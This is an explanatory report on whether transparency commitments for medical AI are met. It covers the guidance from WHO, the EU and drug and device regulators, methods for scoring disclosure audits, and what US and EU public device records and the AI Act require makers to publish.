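# Whether Transparency Commitments for Healthcare AI Are Met in Practice

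## What has been promised, by whom, and with what force

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from patients' data to help with care, for example by marking suspicious shadows on a scan or estimating which patients will get worse. Since 2019, governments, international bodies and companies have published commitments on what other people should be able to find out about this software: whose data it learned from, how its makers tested it, and where it tends to fail. Some of these commitments are laws, but many are principles, guidelines or voluntary pledges, which no authority can enforce.

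A European hospital considering a tool to read chest X-rays wants to know whether the maker tested it on patients like its own, because a model picks up patterns from one group of patients that may not hold in another. In January 2023, one such tool on the European market was SenseCare Chest DR Pro, from the Chinese company SenseTime. It flags abnormal X-rays to help radiologists decide which to read first. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the tool's public documentation and found no open-access scientific paper by the company. The tool's entry in EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, placed the clinical investigation in China and gave a reference code for the study, but no details or results. The hospital could therefore learn which country the tool was tested in, but not who the patients were or how well it performed. The review covered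 only what anyone can obtain, so SenseTime may have told its customers more.

### How medical AI reaches the market

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, which can include software. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* lists the main routes to market, which depend on the device's risk. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. For a device of low to moderate risk, the maker files a "De Novo" request if nothing comparable is on sale, or a 510(k) notification if something is. To obtain 510(k) clearance, the maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one (FDA, *How to Study and Market Your Device*).

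Nearly all medical AI reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, the physician and futurist Mesko counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's AI list in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 had a 510(k), 40 had gone through De Novo and 21 had premarket approval. Of the total, 1,230 were radiology devices. A 510(k) generally doesn't require a new clinical trial, so many of these devices may have no trial to disclose.

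Some software never faces this review. The lowest-risk devices are generally exempt, and in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed certain decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets that change for industry. Software must meet four criteria to qualify, one of which, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, rules out anything that analyses a medical image. The X-ray tool therefore does not qualify, but a program that estimates risk from diagnoses and past admissions in a patient's record might, if it meets the other criteria. The FDA revised its reading of the criteria in January 2026, and *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, predicts that more products will reach the market without premarket review as a result. Outsiders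 will find no public FDA summary for a product that skips the review.

In the EU, a device needs a CE mark to show that it meets EU requirements, and its risk class determines who checks this. Rule 11, reproduced by the German consultancy Johner Institute, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, or in a higher class if a bad decision could do grave harm. Class IIb, which includes SenseCare Chest DR Pro, covers decisions that could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery. Devices from roughly class IIa upwards need approval from a notified body, an independent assessor, according to a lawyer quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, an article from the regulatory affairs society RAPS. The EU's AI Act adds further duties for those same devices. *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, from the law firm Osborne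 Clarke, explains that these duties don't apply to most class I devices or to tools that hospitals build for their own use. The boundary may move, since the European Commission has proposed rewording Rule 11 so that software with little effect on patients is not classed higher than it should be, as RAPS reported.

A clearance or a CE mark shows a hospital that the device has passed the checks for its class. Most transparency commitments instead concern whether the hospital can see the evidence.

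### What each body asked for

The earliest of the four main documents is a set of guidelines for "trustworthy AI", delivered in March 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the European Commission set up. The guidelines apply to every industry, and transparency is one of their seven requirements. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) summarises what transparency involves. Developers should document the decisions their system makes and the process behind them, including how they gathered and labelled the data and which algorithm they used. They should explain decisions as far as possible, in a form suited to the people concerned. Organisations that use AI should explain how far it shapes their decisions and why they deployed it. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and who is responsible for it, and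 stakeholders should be told about its capabilities and limitations. Because none of this is specific to medicine, a maker could claim to have described its system's "limitations" without mentioning that all its test patients came from one country.

The World Health Organization (WHO) got closer to the hospital's question. It published its guidance on AI for health in June 2021, with six principles, as UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021) reported at the time. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, reissued the guidance a year later as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). Under the principle on transparency, developers should give accurate information on:

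- the assumptions and limitations of the technology, and its operating protocols
- the properties of the data, including how they collected, processed and labelled it
- how they developed the model.

WHO wants this information before a tool is designed and deployed, and regularly after it is approved. It also wants developers to test tools in the settings where people will use them, and to make those tests transparent and broad enough to reveal differences by race, ethnicity, gender and age. It says health institutions should regularly publish how they decided to adopt a tool, what they use it for, its known limitations and how they will re-evaluate it.

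WHO asks that information "be published or documented". Read literally, this allows a company to comply by documenting everything and publishing nothing, although that reading makes little sense given WHO's stated purpose that the information should allow "meaningful public consultation and debate". WHO has since added guidance on regulation (2023) and on large multi-modal models (2025), which handle text and images together. Both appear in BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025).

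In October 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly issued ten principles, which the British agency published as *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). Two of them bear directly on the X-ray tool. Under principle 3, the patients in the clinical study and in the training and test data should represent the device's intended patients, for example in age, sex, race and ethnicity. Under principle 9, users should have ready access to the intended use, the performance for appropriate subgroups, the characteristics of the training and test data, the acceptable inputs, the known limitations, and guidance on reading the output and fitting the tool into clinical work. A maker can follow principle 3 alone by testing on a representative mix of patients without disclosing it, or principle 9 alone by disclosing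 that it tested in a single country.

The 2021 principles gave little detail on how to inform users, as the trade publication MedTech Dive noted when the same three agencies returned to the subject. Their second document, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2024), defines transparency as the degree to which "appropriate information" about a device "is clearly communicated to relevant audiences". It is the most specific of the four documents on what a buyer would want to know. The agencies recommend disclosing known biases and ways the device fails, confidence intervals for its outputs, summaries of clinical studies, and any patient groups poorly represented in the training or clinical data. They also suggest telling users when the input will not match the data used to develop the device, and how to run an acceptance test at their own site. If the hospital had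 received all this, it would have its answer, or at least a clear statement that no answer exists.

The agencies' advice on where to put the information suits buyers less well. They advise putting it in the user interface, in a broad sense that includes labelling, packaging and training as well as the screen. They note that people may need detailed information when they consider acquiring a device, but a hospital that has not yet bought the tool has seen little of its interface.

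Companies have also signed voluntary pledges on health AI. Developers can publish a model card, which is a short standard description of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Fehr and colleagues cite model cards as one of the reporting formats available to vendors.

### Five audiences

The word "disclosed" does not specify who receives the information. At least five audiences have an interest in how a medical AI product works, and their access to that information differs widely.

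The regulator (in Europe, largely the notified body) sees the application file. The buyer can question the vendor before signing and write the answers into the contract. The clinician relies on the manual, the training and what the tool displays, and may be liable if the tool's output is misleading. Patients want to know whether the tool works for people like them, and mostly hear about it from the clinician, if at all. The public, including researchers, journalists and hospitals that are not yet customers, can see only published information.

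On its web page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA links each device to a public record and warns that the summaries there leave out most of what an application may contain. A maker can therefore be fully open with the agency while a reader of the summary learns very little, without either the maker or the agency breaking any rule.

Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues (2022), in *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, put 78 questions to developers who had volunteered, and followed up with a call. The analysis covered three tools. One, already on sale, screens X-rays for a type of cancer. Its developer reported having compared performance across subgroups of patients and found no differences, but would not give the details. It also would not reveal where its training data came from, when and with which machines the images were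 taken, or how many there were. It cited business constraints. The assessors still gave it 67% for transparency, based on its other answers. The public learned much less, because the companies' reports are confidential and the study does not name the products. Three volunteers are too few to establish a general rate, though volunteers are probably more forthcoming than the average company.

The obstacle was different for another tool in the pilot, which checks on X-rays whether a breathing or feeding tube is in the right place. Its developer had trained it on an open dataset and did not know when the images were recorded or on what equipment, so no commitment to disclose could have made the developer report these facts.

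The four documents also differ in their intended audience. In the 2021 principles, MHRA and its partners focus on users, such as healthcare providers and patients. In 2024 the FDA and its partners added administrators, payors and governing bodies, but not people with no connection to the device. Fehr and colleagues read both WHO and the EU expert group as calling for communication to the public. That is a fair reading of WHO but a stretch for the expert group, at least based on the European Commission's summary, in which information about capabilities and limitations goes to the "stakeholders involved". A vendor with an excellent manual but an empty website is therefore acting against the spirit of the WHO guidance while following much of what the three regulators recommend.

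### How binding the commitments are

The table ranks the kinds of commitment from the most to the least binding.

| Kind of commitment | Example | Who has to act | What "met" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | EU device rules, EU AI Act | Every company within its scope | The company does what the law demands, for the audience the law names |
| Certification condition | US rules that required certified health record software to show facts about its decision-support tools | Companies that want the certificate | The product satisfies the condition while it applies |
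| Voluntary pledge | Industry pledges on health AI | Companies that signed | The signatory does what it said it would |
| Principle or guideline | EU expert group (2019), WHO (2021), the three regulators (2021 and 2024) | Nobody | Makers and hospitals choose to follow the advice |

The four documents that describe disclosure in most detail are all in the bottom row. The European Commission stated that the expert group's guidelines are non-binding and create no new legal obligations, but that existing law on safety and data protection already covers some of the same matters. The ITU labelled its edition of the WHO text "informative". The three regulators offered their 2024 principles as "considerations" and used the phrase "good practice" throughout.

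Strong wording does not reliably indicate force. WHO writes that transparency "requires" publication or documentation, but it has no power over vendors. Regulators use the mildest wording, but they can keep a device off the market. Manufacturers are free to ignore the regulators' advice, though one with a pending application presumably reads it with some care.

A recommendation can be "met" only in the sense of being followed. SenseTime never promised WHO anything, so if it publishes no test results, it has declined advice. The sensible question is how many makers follow the advice, and on which points. A product can also predate the advice. CAD4TB, a tool that looks for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, went on sale in 2014, five years before the earliest of the four documents. WHO's request to keep publishing after approval still applies to such a product, but its maker could hardly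 have planned for it.

A signatory to a pledge has given its word, so the test is whether it did what it wrote. A company that pledged very little and did it has met its commitment, even though a competitor that signed nothing may publish far more. Compliance with a law depends on whether the company did what the text requires. If the text only requires it to inform the regulator, it can comply fully without telling the public anything. Device law doesn't apply to a program that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

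Fehr and colleagues suspect that vendors disclose so little mainly because the guidelines are voluntary, and they want legislators to make specific public disclosures compulsory. Vendors usually object that details of training data are trade secrets. Such a law would also be hard to draft because, according to the regulators' own text, the information worth sharing "will vary" with the risks of the device and the needs of its users. Legislators would have to define the key terms that the guidelines leave open. WHO asks for "sufficient" information, while the 2021 principles use the word "essential" and the 2024 principles use "appropriate". Until someone decides what those words cover for a chest X-ray tool, its maker and its critics can both claim to be right about whether it meets the guidelines.

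## How recommendations become a checklist and a score

A transparency audit checks a product against the published guidance. The auditor must first decide what words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate" mean in practice. The auditor then turns the chosen commitments into items, which are single checkable questions such as "Does the maker state the number of training cases?", looks for answers in the available documents, and awards points. A product's transparency score is the points it earns divided by the points it could earn. Every step involves judgement, and two careful auditors can give the same product scores more than ten percentage points apart.

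### Choosing the commitments

Reporting standards, which list what researchers should include when they write up a study, are worded more precisely than the guidance from WHO, the EU expert group and the three medical device regulators.

- TRIPOD+AI is for studies that develop a prediction model or test its performance. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out its 27 items, many of which have several parts.
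- CONSORT-AI is for reports of clinical trials that test an AI tool.
- DECIDE-AI is for the stage before large trials, when clinicians first use a tool on a small number of real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, list 17 items specific to AI and 10 generic ones.

Model cards are similar, except that they describe a model and not a study.

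The main argument for using an established standard is that many people agreed on its contents. For TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues began with 65 candidate items and surveyed experts twice, with 170 and then 200 respondents. An item normally needed support from at least 70% of respondents. DECIDE-AI drew on 151 experts from 18 countries. For the 2022 pilot by Fehr and colleagues, two team members compiled the survey from 21 guidelines and other sources, and three colleagues reviewed it. Their survey suits products better, but it depends more on the judgement of a few people. For example, the DECIDE-AI team dropped both of its candidate items on health economics, which many experts considered a separate subject. The pilot survey includes a question about cost savings, so a developer with no cost analysis loses a point.

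The table shows what information each document calls for. For CONSORT-AI and model cards, most ticks follow Fehr and colleagues, who noted which guidance had suggested each survey question and warned that their notes may be incomplete. CONSORT-AI also extends an older standard for all clinical trials, and the DECIDE-AI column covers only the main subjects in DECIDE-AI. A blank is therefore less reliable than a tick. The EU column includes an assessment list that the expert group published in 2020.

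| Information | WHO | EU expert group | Three regulators | TRIPOD+AI | CONSORT-AI | DECIDE-AI | Model cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Training data: place or equipment | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Annotation: who labelled the data, or how | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Demographics of the patients in the data | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Patients' consent | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
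| Test patients or test sites | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Performance in subgroups | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Caveats: unsuitable or untested uses | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Possible harm, or analysis of errors | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Role in decisions, or skills users need | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Monitoring after release | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |

Only the policy documents cover monitoring. A paper cannot report what happens after its publication, so an auditor who works from the reporting standards alone could easily leave monitoring out. The clinical standards are more useful on how people work with a tool. CONSORT-AI covers human-AI interaction, the skills users need and the analysis of errors, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. Early items in the DECIDE-AI checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma,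 Are we reporting well*, cover the intended patients, the intended users and where the tool is meant to fit into the patients' care.

### Splitting recommendations into items

Most recommendations combine several requests. WHO, for example, advises developers to explain how they collected, processed and labelled their data, and a developer could easily explain only the labelling. The pilot survey therefore has separate questions on where and when the developer collected the data, which instruments it used, and who labelled the data. The labelling question also covers the number of experts involved and their years of experience.

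*Uniformity in measuring adherence to reporting guidelines*, by Heus, Damen and colleagues, does the same for the original TRIPOD standard of 2015. For example, it splits the item on study setting, "including number and location of centres", into three elements: the setting, the number of centres and their location. A scorer marks each element "yes", "no", "referenced" (the information is in another publication that the paper cites) or "not applicable". The form for the newer standard is longer, with 136 elements in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, by De Kanter, Kaul and colleagues.

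The auditor then needs a rule for combining the elements. Suppose an item asks for the setting, the country and the number of centres, and a paper omits the number of centres. Heus and colleagues generally require every applicable element, so the paper scores 0 for this item. It would score 0.5 on a scale with half marks, or two-thirds of a point if each element counted separately. The strict rule denies makers credit for partial reporting, but unlike the other two, it doesn't distinguish a nearly complete answer from an empty one. Heus and colleagues recommend recording every element separately, so that the auditor can change the rule later without rereading the documents.

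Written guidance for scorers also has to cover minor ambiguities. For example, some papers never state the number of centres, but the hospital's name makes it obvious that there was only one. Under the TRIPOD scoring form, *Assessing adherence of prediction model reports to the TRIPOD guideline*, scorers should mark this item "yes".

### Deciding what counts as disclosure

The pilot used a common three-point scale: 1 for sufficient information, 0.5 for partial information and 0 for none. A developer got 0 for leaving a question blank or answering "don't know" or "not able to disclose". In many cases it also got 0 for answering "no", for example when it had not carried out a particular test.

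This last rule is debatable, because a developer that says it did no test gets the same mark as one that stays silent, even though it has given the reader useful information. For some TRIPOD+AI items, a statement that the work was not done is enough. Researchers who prepared no study protocol, or who did not involve patients in the research, satisfy the item by saying so. That seems the better rule for an audit of disclosure. The pilot's rule makes more sense if the auditor also wants the score to reflect how thoroughly the developer tested its tool, but the score then mixes disclosure with testing. The auditor should write down the chosen rule before scoring starts and record the reason for each zero.

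### The 2022 pilot

Fehr and colleagues recruited developers through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts between May and September 2021. Six responded, but the survey worked for only three of their tools. Of the other three, one made no predictions, and another used precalculated odds ratios instead of learning from data. The third combined several models, and its developer gave up because reporting on all of them was too difficult.

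Two of the three remaining tools were described earlier, and they look for cancer and check the position of tubes on X-rays. The third looks for a type of cancer in images of tissue samples. For each tool, one data scientist answered the questions, which took 45 to 75 minutes. Two assessors then scored 67 of the 78 questions, leaving out eight that were mainly about the respondent and three that invited optional comments.

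| Section (points available) | Tissue tool | Tube tool | X-ray cancer tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use (8) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Machine learning method (12) | 8 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Training data (24) | 16.5 | 15 | 14.5 |
| Law and ethics (8) | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Validation (13) | 4 | 8 | 10.5 |
| Caveats (2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total (67) | 39.5 (59.0%) | 45 (67.2%) | 45 (67.2%) |

The tube tool and the X-ray cancer tool got the same total score for different reasons. The tube tool's developer could even share its source code, while the cancer tool's developer kept its method largely secret but had done more validation and reported its caveats fully. A hospital would probably care more about validation and caveats than about source code, but the total doesn't show which tool did better on them. Fehr and colleagues doubt that overall scores are comparable between tools.

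The tube tool's developer reported no caveats in the survey. On the follow-up call, its data scientist said that the tool was not recommended for one of the outcomes it predicts, because it had predicted that outcome poorly, and that it should not be used on children, because nobody had tested it on them. The assessors would have missed both warnings if they had relied on the written answers alone. However, they could not verify what the developers told them.

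Some of the marks also reflect the quality of the work. The tube tool's developer stated that hospitals could use the tool anywhere, but got 0 because it gave too little evidence. It got another 0 for studying the model's uncertainty by reviewing wrong predictions with a clinician, which the assessors did not consider a valid method. A pure measure of disclosure would have given the developer some credit, because it had disclosed its claim and its method. The team also calculated a separate "trustworthiness" score from 42 of the questions, but designed the marking so that each of these questions received the same mark on both scales.

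### From marks to a percentage

An invented product shows how much the arithmetic matters. The audit has 20 items worth one point each, in four groups.

| Group | Points earned | Points available | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Development | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Validation | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Caveats | 0.5 | 3 | 16.7% |
| All items | 7.5 | 20 | 37.5% |

The plain score is 7.5 ÷ 20, or 37.5%. It is easy to follow, but because every item has the same weight and half of the items concern development, development makes up half of the score. This may be only because questions about training data are easy to think of.

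The auditor can instead average the four group scores:

(100 + 20 + 60 + 16.7) ÷ 4 = 49.2%

Each subject now counts equally, however many questions it has. This makes sense if caveats matter as much to a hospital as development does, but it gives items in small groups much more weight. Each intended-use item is now worth 12.5 percentage points and each development item only 2.5, even though nearly every maker readily states what its product is for. In the pilot, averaging the six sections in the same way would break the tie, giving the X-ray cancer tool 73.9% and the tube tool 65.1%.

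The auditor's third choice is how to score questions that don't apply. Suppose four of the unanswered development items are about scanners and image sizes, but the product reads laboratory results. If the auditor drops them, 16 items remain and the score becomes 7.5 ÷ 16, or 46.9%. This is fairer, because the product should not lose points over images it never uses. But the score rises by more than nine points without the maker publishing anything new, so the auditor has to justify each exclusion. Makers also have an incentive to call awkward questions inapplicable, and the pilot's assessors gave 0 when they found such a claim invalid. Giving the product full marks for the four items would be too generous, because its score of 11.5 ÷ 20, or 57.5%, would include credit for information that does not exist.

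The effect can be larger in real reviews. *Methodological quality of radiomic-based prognostic studies in gastric cancer* scored 22 studies that used features of medical scans to predict how patients would fare. On average, the studies met 20.45 of 35 TRIPOD items (58.4%). The review reported 73.05% because it excluded seven items, most of which concern testing an existing model on new data. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which items the review excluded.

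### Checking whether scorers agree

Two people can read the same document and mark it differently, so an audit should have at least two scorers who work independently. When three members of the team behind the TRIPOD form tested it on six studies, 16 items caused disagreement or uncertainty more than once. Heus and colleagues found that the hardest items were the ones requiring interpretation, sometimes signalled by phrases such as "if relevant". An author's own completed checklist does not replace independent scoring. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* reviewed 140 studies, and the only one that had published a completed checklist scored 52%, below the median of 57%.

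Suppose two scorers each answer "yes" or "no" to the same 20 items and agree on 16 of them, or 80%. Some of that agreement could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each scorer says "yes".

Each scorer says "yes" to 9 items and "no" to 11. If they answered independently at these rates, the chance that both say "yes" to an item would be 9/20 × 9/20 = 0.2025. The chance that both say "no" would be 11/20 × 11/20 = 0.3025. The expected agreement is the sum, 0.505, which gives:

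kappa = (0.80 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505) = 0.295 ÷ 0.495 ≈ 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These scorers agree well beyond chance, but they should discuss the four disputed items and perhaps reword them. Each scorer accepted two items that the other rejected, so both would give the product a score of 9 ÷ 20, or 45%, and comparing only their totals would have hidden the disagreement.

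Kappa can be low despite high agreement when a product discloses very little. Suppose each scorer finds only two items disclosed, and they pick different ones. They still agree on 16 of 20 items, but the agreement expected by chance is 0.82, so kappa falls to about −0.11. The figure seems harsh given that they agreed on 16 blanks, although they did not agree on any disclosed item. Gwet's AC1, an alternative measure, is less affected by this kind of imbalance. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* reported an AC1 of 0.97 and raw agreement of 97% for a screening task in which reviewers rejected nearly everything. Publishing raw agreement together with a corrected measure is good practice, because either can mislead on its own.

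Fehr and colleagues used two scorers in the pilot but did not publish a figure for how closely the two agreed. In their later European audit, one author did all the scoring.

### Why scores from different checklists are not comparable

Two tools in the pilot scored 67%, and the median for the 140 radiology studies was 57%. The pilot used confidential answers and a follow-up call, while the radiology review used published papers, and the two checklists contain different questions, so the higher scores do not show that the tools' developers were more open. The same problem affects a 17-category score for US devices and the 55-question audit of European ones.

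Even the same team's scores may not be comparable over time. For the European audit, Fehr and colleagues condensed the survey's section on machine learning methods into a single question and added 15 questions on ethics. The tube tool had earned 11 of its 45 points in the machine learning section, so it would lose most of those points under the new survey even if its developer disclosed the same information. TRIPOD scores have a similar problem. TRIPOD+AI replaced the 2015 version and added items on fairness, patient involvement and data sharing, so a paper that scored well on the old list could score much worse on the new one.

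Scores from the same checklist may still not be comparable. Heus and colleagues cite a review of studies that measured compliance with STARD, a standard for research on diagnostic tests. Those studies differed in how many items they assessed and in what they accepted as complete reporting. To compare two products fairly, an auditor has to score both on the same items by the same rules, preferably with the same scorers. If earlier auditors published their marks for every item, a later auditor can at least compare the items that both checklists share.

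## Which public records exist and what they must contain

For medical devices, most of the documents an auditor can check against the checklist are records that the law requires, and the law also determines their contents. WHO and the three regulators recommend publishing much information that these records have no field for. A maker can therefore complete every record correctly without telling a hospital where the X-rays used to train or test its tool came from.

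### The US file

The starting point for finding a US device's records is the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, which gives each product's name, maker, decision date and submission number and links to its public record. The list had 950 devices in August 2024 and over 1,250 by July 2025, according to *FDA Oversight*, a brief from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025). Mesko's later count was above 1,600. The FDA does not present the list as complete, so a device missing from it may still use AI.

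For most devices the link leads to a 510(k) summary. The rule on its contents dates from 1992, with an amendment in 1994, and appears in eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary*, part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations. Every summary must contain:

- the maker's contact details and the date
- the name of the device, and of the older device to which the maker compares it
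- a description of the device and how it works, such as the maker might put in its promotional material
- the intended use, including the diseases concerned and, "where appropriate", the patients
- a comparison of the new device's technology with the older one's.

The rule's examples of technology are design, material, chemical composition and energy source, which suit a catheter better than an algorithm.

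The summary must include a "brief discussion" of the nonclinical and clinical tests, and the conclusions drawn from them, only if the FDA's decision relied partly on performance data. For clinical tests, the discussion must describe, where applicable, the people on whom the maker tested the device. However, makers of X-ray tools often test them on stored images, and the rule does not specify whether that counts as a clinical test. If it doesn't, the rule does not require the maker to describe the patients. The rule does not mention training data, results for subgroups or monitoring after sale.

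These omissions make sense because the summary is meant to explain why the FDA found the new device equivalent to an old one. The FDA accepts amendments only until it makes that decision, so the summary describes the device as it was at clearance, and the version on sale may be newer. Makers with a predetermined change control plan can make the changes it describes without another review, as Sandalow and colleagues explain.

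The rule's one open-ended clause requires a summary to include any other information that the FDA reasonably considers necessary. On its face, this would allow the agency to ask for training data or subgroup results without rewriting the rule.

Some devices have no summary because the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) allows a maker to file a 510(k) "statement" instead, promising to send its safety and effectiveness information, minus trade secrets and patients' identities, to anyone who asks. An auditor then has to write to the company for that information.

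The other two routes to market produce fuller records. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it publishes a decision summary written by its own reviewers. After a premarket approval, it publishes the labelling and a summary of safety and effectiveness data, which describes the clinical studies at length. But few AI devices have taken either route.

A De Novo decision also creates a new device type with "special controls" that every later device of that type must meet. In June 2026, for example, the FDA created a type for software that measures structures in radiology images and has a change control plan, according to the Johner Institute. The special controls for software that sorts radiology images by urgency would probably cover a US version of the chest X-ray tool. They require the labelling to describe the test data and to give results with confidence intervals and a breakdown by factors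 such as disease stage and imaging equipment. So US law already requires some makers to put much of what the hospital wants to know in the labelling, but the FDA does not routinely publish the labelling of cleared devices.

Two more FDA databases cover what happens after a device goes on sale. MAUDE holds the reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that manufacturers must legally submit, and a separate database lists recalls and the reasons for them. Both gain new entries over time, unlike a 510(k) summary, but they record incidents and don't measure accuracy. If a radiologist reads an X-ray too late because the software gave it low priority, and nobody traces the delay to the software, neither database will include the case.

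### The FDA's unfinished proposal

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that would narrow this gap. It recommended that makers include more information about the AI in the public summary and proposed a model card as the format.

Two months earlier, the agency's advisory committee on digital health had gone further when it discussed devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. Members recommended that the FDA require makers to disclose the intended use, the training data and estimated error rates, possibly on model cards, according to Sandalow and colleagues. Members also warned that a maker who builds on a commercial model from a company such as OpenAI may be unable to find out what data that company used.

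The draft also covers labelling, which should state that the device uses AI, describe its inputs and outputs, and report its performance and any known risks or sources of bias. According to the Johner Institute's summary, the maker should explain in the application how it collected, processed and annotated its data, and should test performance in subgroups. Since labelling is for users and the application is for the agency, the public would benefit mainly from the model card and the longer summary.

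The guidance still appears to be a draft. The Johner Institute described it as one in an overview updated after mid-October 2026, although the overview misdates the draft to January 2026. Sandalow and colleagues describe the labelling points as FDA expectations for makers, which is too strong for a draft. Even final FDA guidance is only a recommendation, so finalising it would not by itself make model cards compulsory.

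### The European file

In Europe the main public source is EUDAMED. Registering devices there was voluntary for years but is now compulsory. The European Commission's *Welcome to the EUDAMED information centre* lists six modules, four of which became mandatory on 28 May 2026. *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026), a notice from the Irish regulator HPRA, gives the deadlines for older products.

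| Module | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies | Compulsory since 28 May 2026 |
| Devices | Compulsory since 28 May 2026 for new devices and since 28 November 2026 for those already on the market |
| Notified bodies and certificates | Compulsory for new certificates; notified bodies have until 28 May 2027 to enter older ones |
| Market surveillance | Compulsory since 28 May 2026, but for authorities' use only |
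| Incidents and post-market surveillance | Not yet compulsory |
| Clinical investigations | Not yet compulsory |

The restriction on the market surveillance module comes from *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), a notice from the Austrian regulator BASG. According to Esser's *Milestone for EU Medical Device Regulation*, a page from the consultancy RegDesk, the last two modules were still pending on 22 June 2026. A module becomes mandatory six months after the European Commission gives notice that it works, so neither could become mandatory before late December. In the meantime, manufacturers report incidents through national systems.

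An auditor can therefore now treat a missing device as a warning sign, but could not when Fehr and colleagues looked up SenseCare Chest DR Pro in January 2023. A missing certificate is not evidence of a problem until the end of May 2027.

A device's entry is mostly for identifying and tracing the device. It gives the name, identification codes, risk class, certificate and countries of sale. It also has a field for the reference number of any clinical investigation, which is presumably why SenseTime's entry gave a code for its study but no results. Entries have no field for the training data or the patients in the tests. The unfinished module on clinical investigations might not help with SenseTime's product, because the European Union's Medical Devices Regulation requires authorisation from the member states in which a company conducts a study, and SenseTime conducted its study in China.

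The certificate data can be more revealing. Under the same regulation, a notified body may restrict a device to certain groups of patients. It must enter any such restriction in EUDAMED, along with any certificates it has refused, suspended or withdrawn, and the public must have access to this information. Such a restriction is the closest thing in the public records to a deployment caveat, meaning a stated limit on the patients, settings or equipment for which the maker has tested its product.

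For some devices, EUDAMED will also hold a summary of safety and clinical performance. Under the rule reproduced in Medical Device HQ's *MDR Article 32*, the maker writes the summary in language that the intended user and, if relevant, the patient can understand, and the notified body validates and uploads it. The summary covers the target patients, the clinical evaluation, follow-up after sale, the training that users need, and the remaining risks. The maker must update it at least once a year if there is reason to, so it can include later findings that a 510(k) summary cannot.

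However, this duty applies only to implantable and class III devices. Software is in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. SenseCare Chest DR Pro is in class IIb, so SenseTime does not have to write a summary. Its clinical evaluation report is part of the technical documentation, which the notified body can examine but the public cannot. Some makers of devices outside class III may not have run a clinical study, because the European Union lets them rely on non-clinical tests if they can justify it.

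The remaining record is the instructions for use, which every device above class IIa must have. Makers of class I and class IIa devices can leave them out if people can use the device safely without them. The instructions state the intended purpose, the target patients and users, the device's performance, and its risks and contraindications. EU device law also requires makers that have a website to keep safety and performance information for users available on it. The law doesn't specify whether makers may put this information behind a customer login, which could keep out an auditor who isn't a customer.

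### What the AI Act will add, and when

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to turning the recommendations into law. It requires providers, the companies that put a high-risk AI system on the market, to give instructions for use to deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and how people should oversee it. "When appropriate", they must also cover its performance for specific groups of people and give relevant information about the training and test data.

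This would answer most of the hospital's question, provided the maker agrees that the information is appropriate. But Article 13 does not require the maker to tell anyone except deployers. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of official EU guidance, notes that makers can combine their AI Act paperwork with their existing device documentation. A maker that puts everything in one manual may still have to make the AI information available on its website.

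None of this applies yet. The duties for medical devices were due to start on 2 August 2027, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The same regulation largely removed machinery from the Act's direct scope but left medical devices within it.

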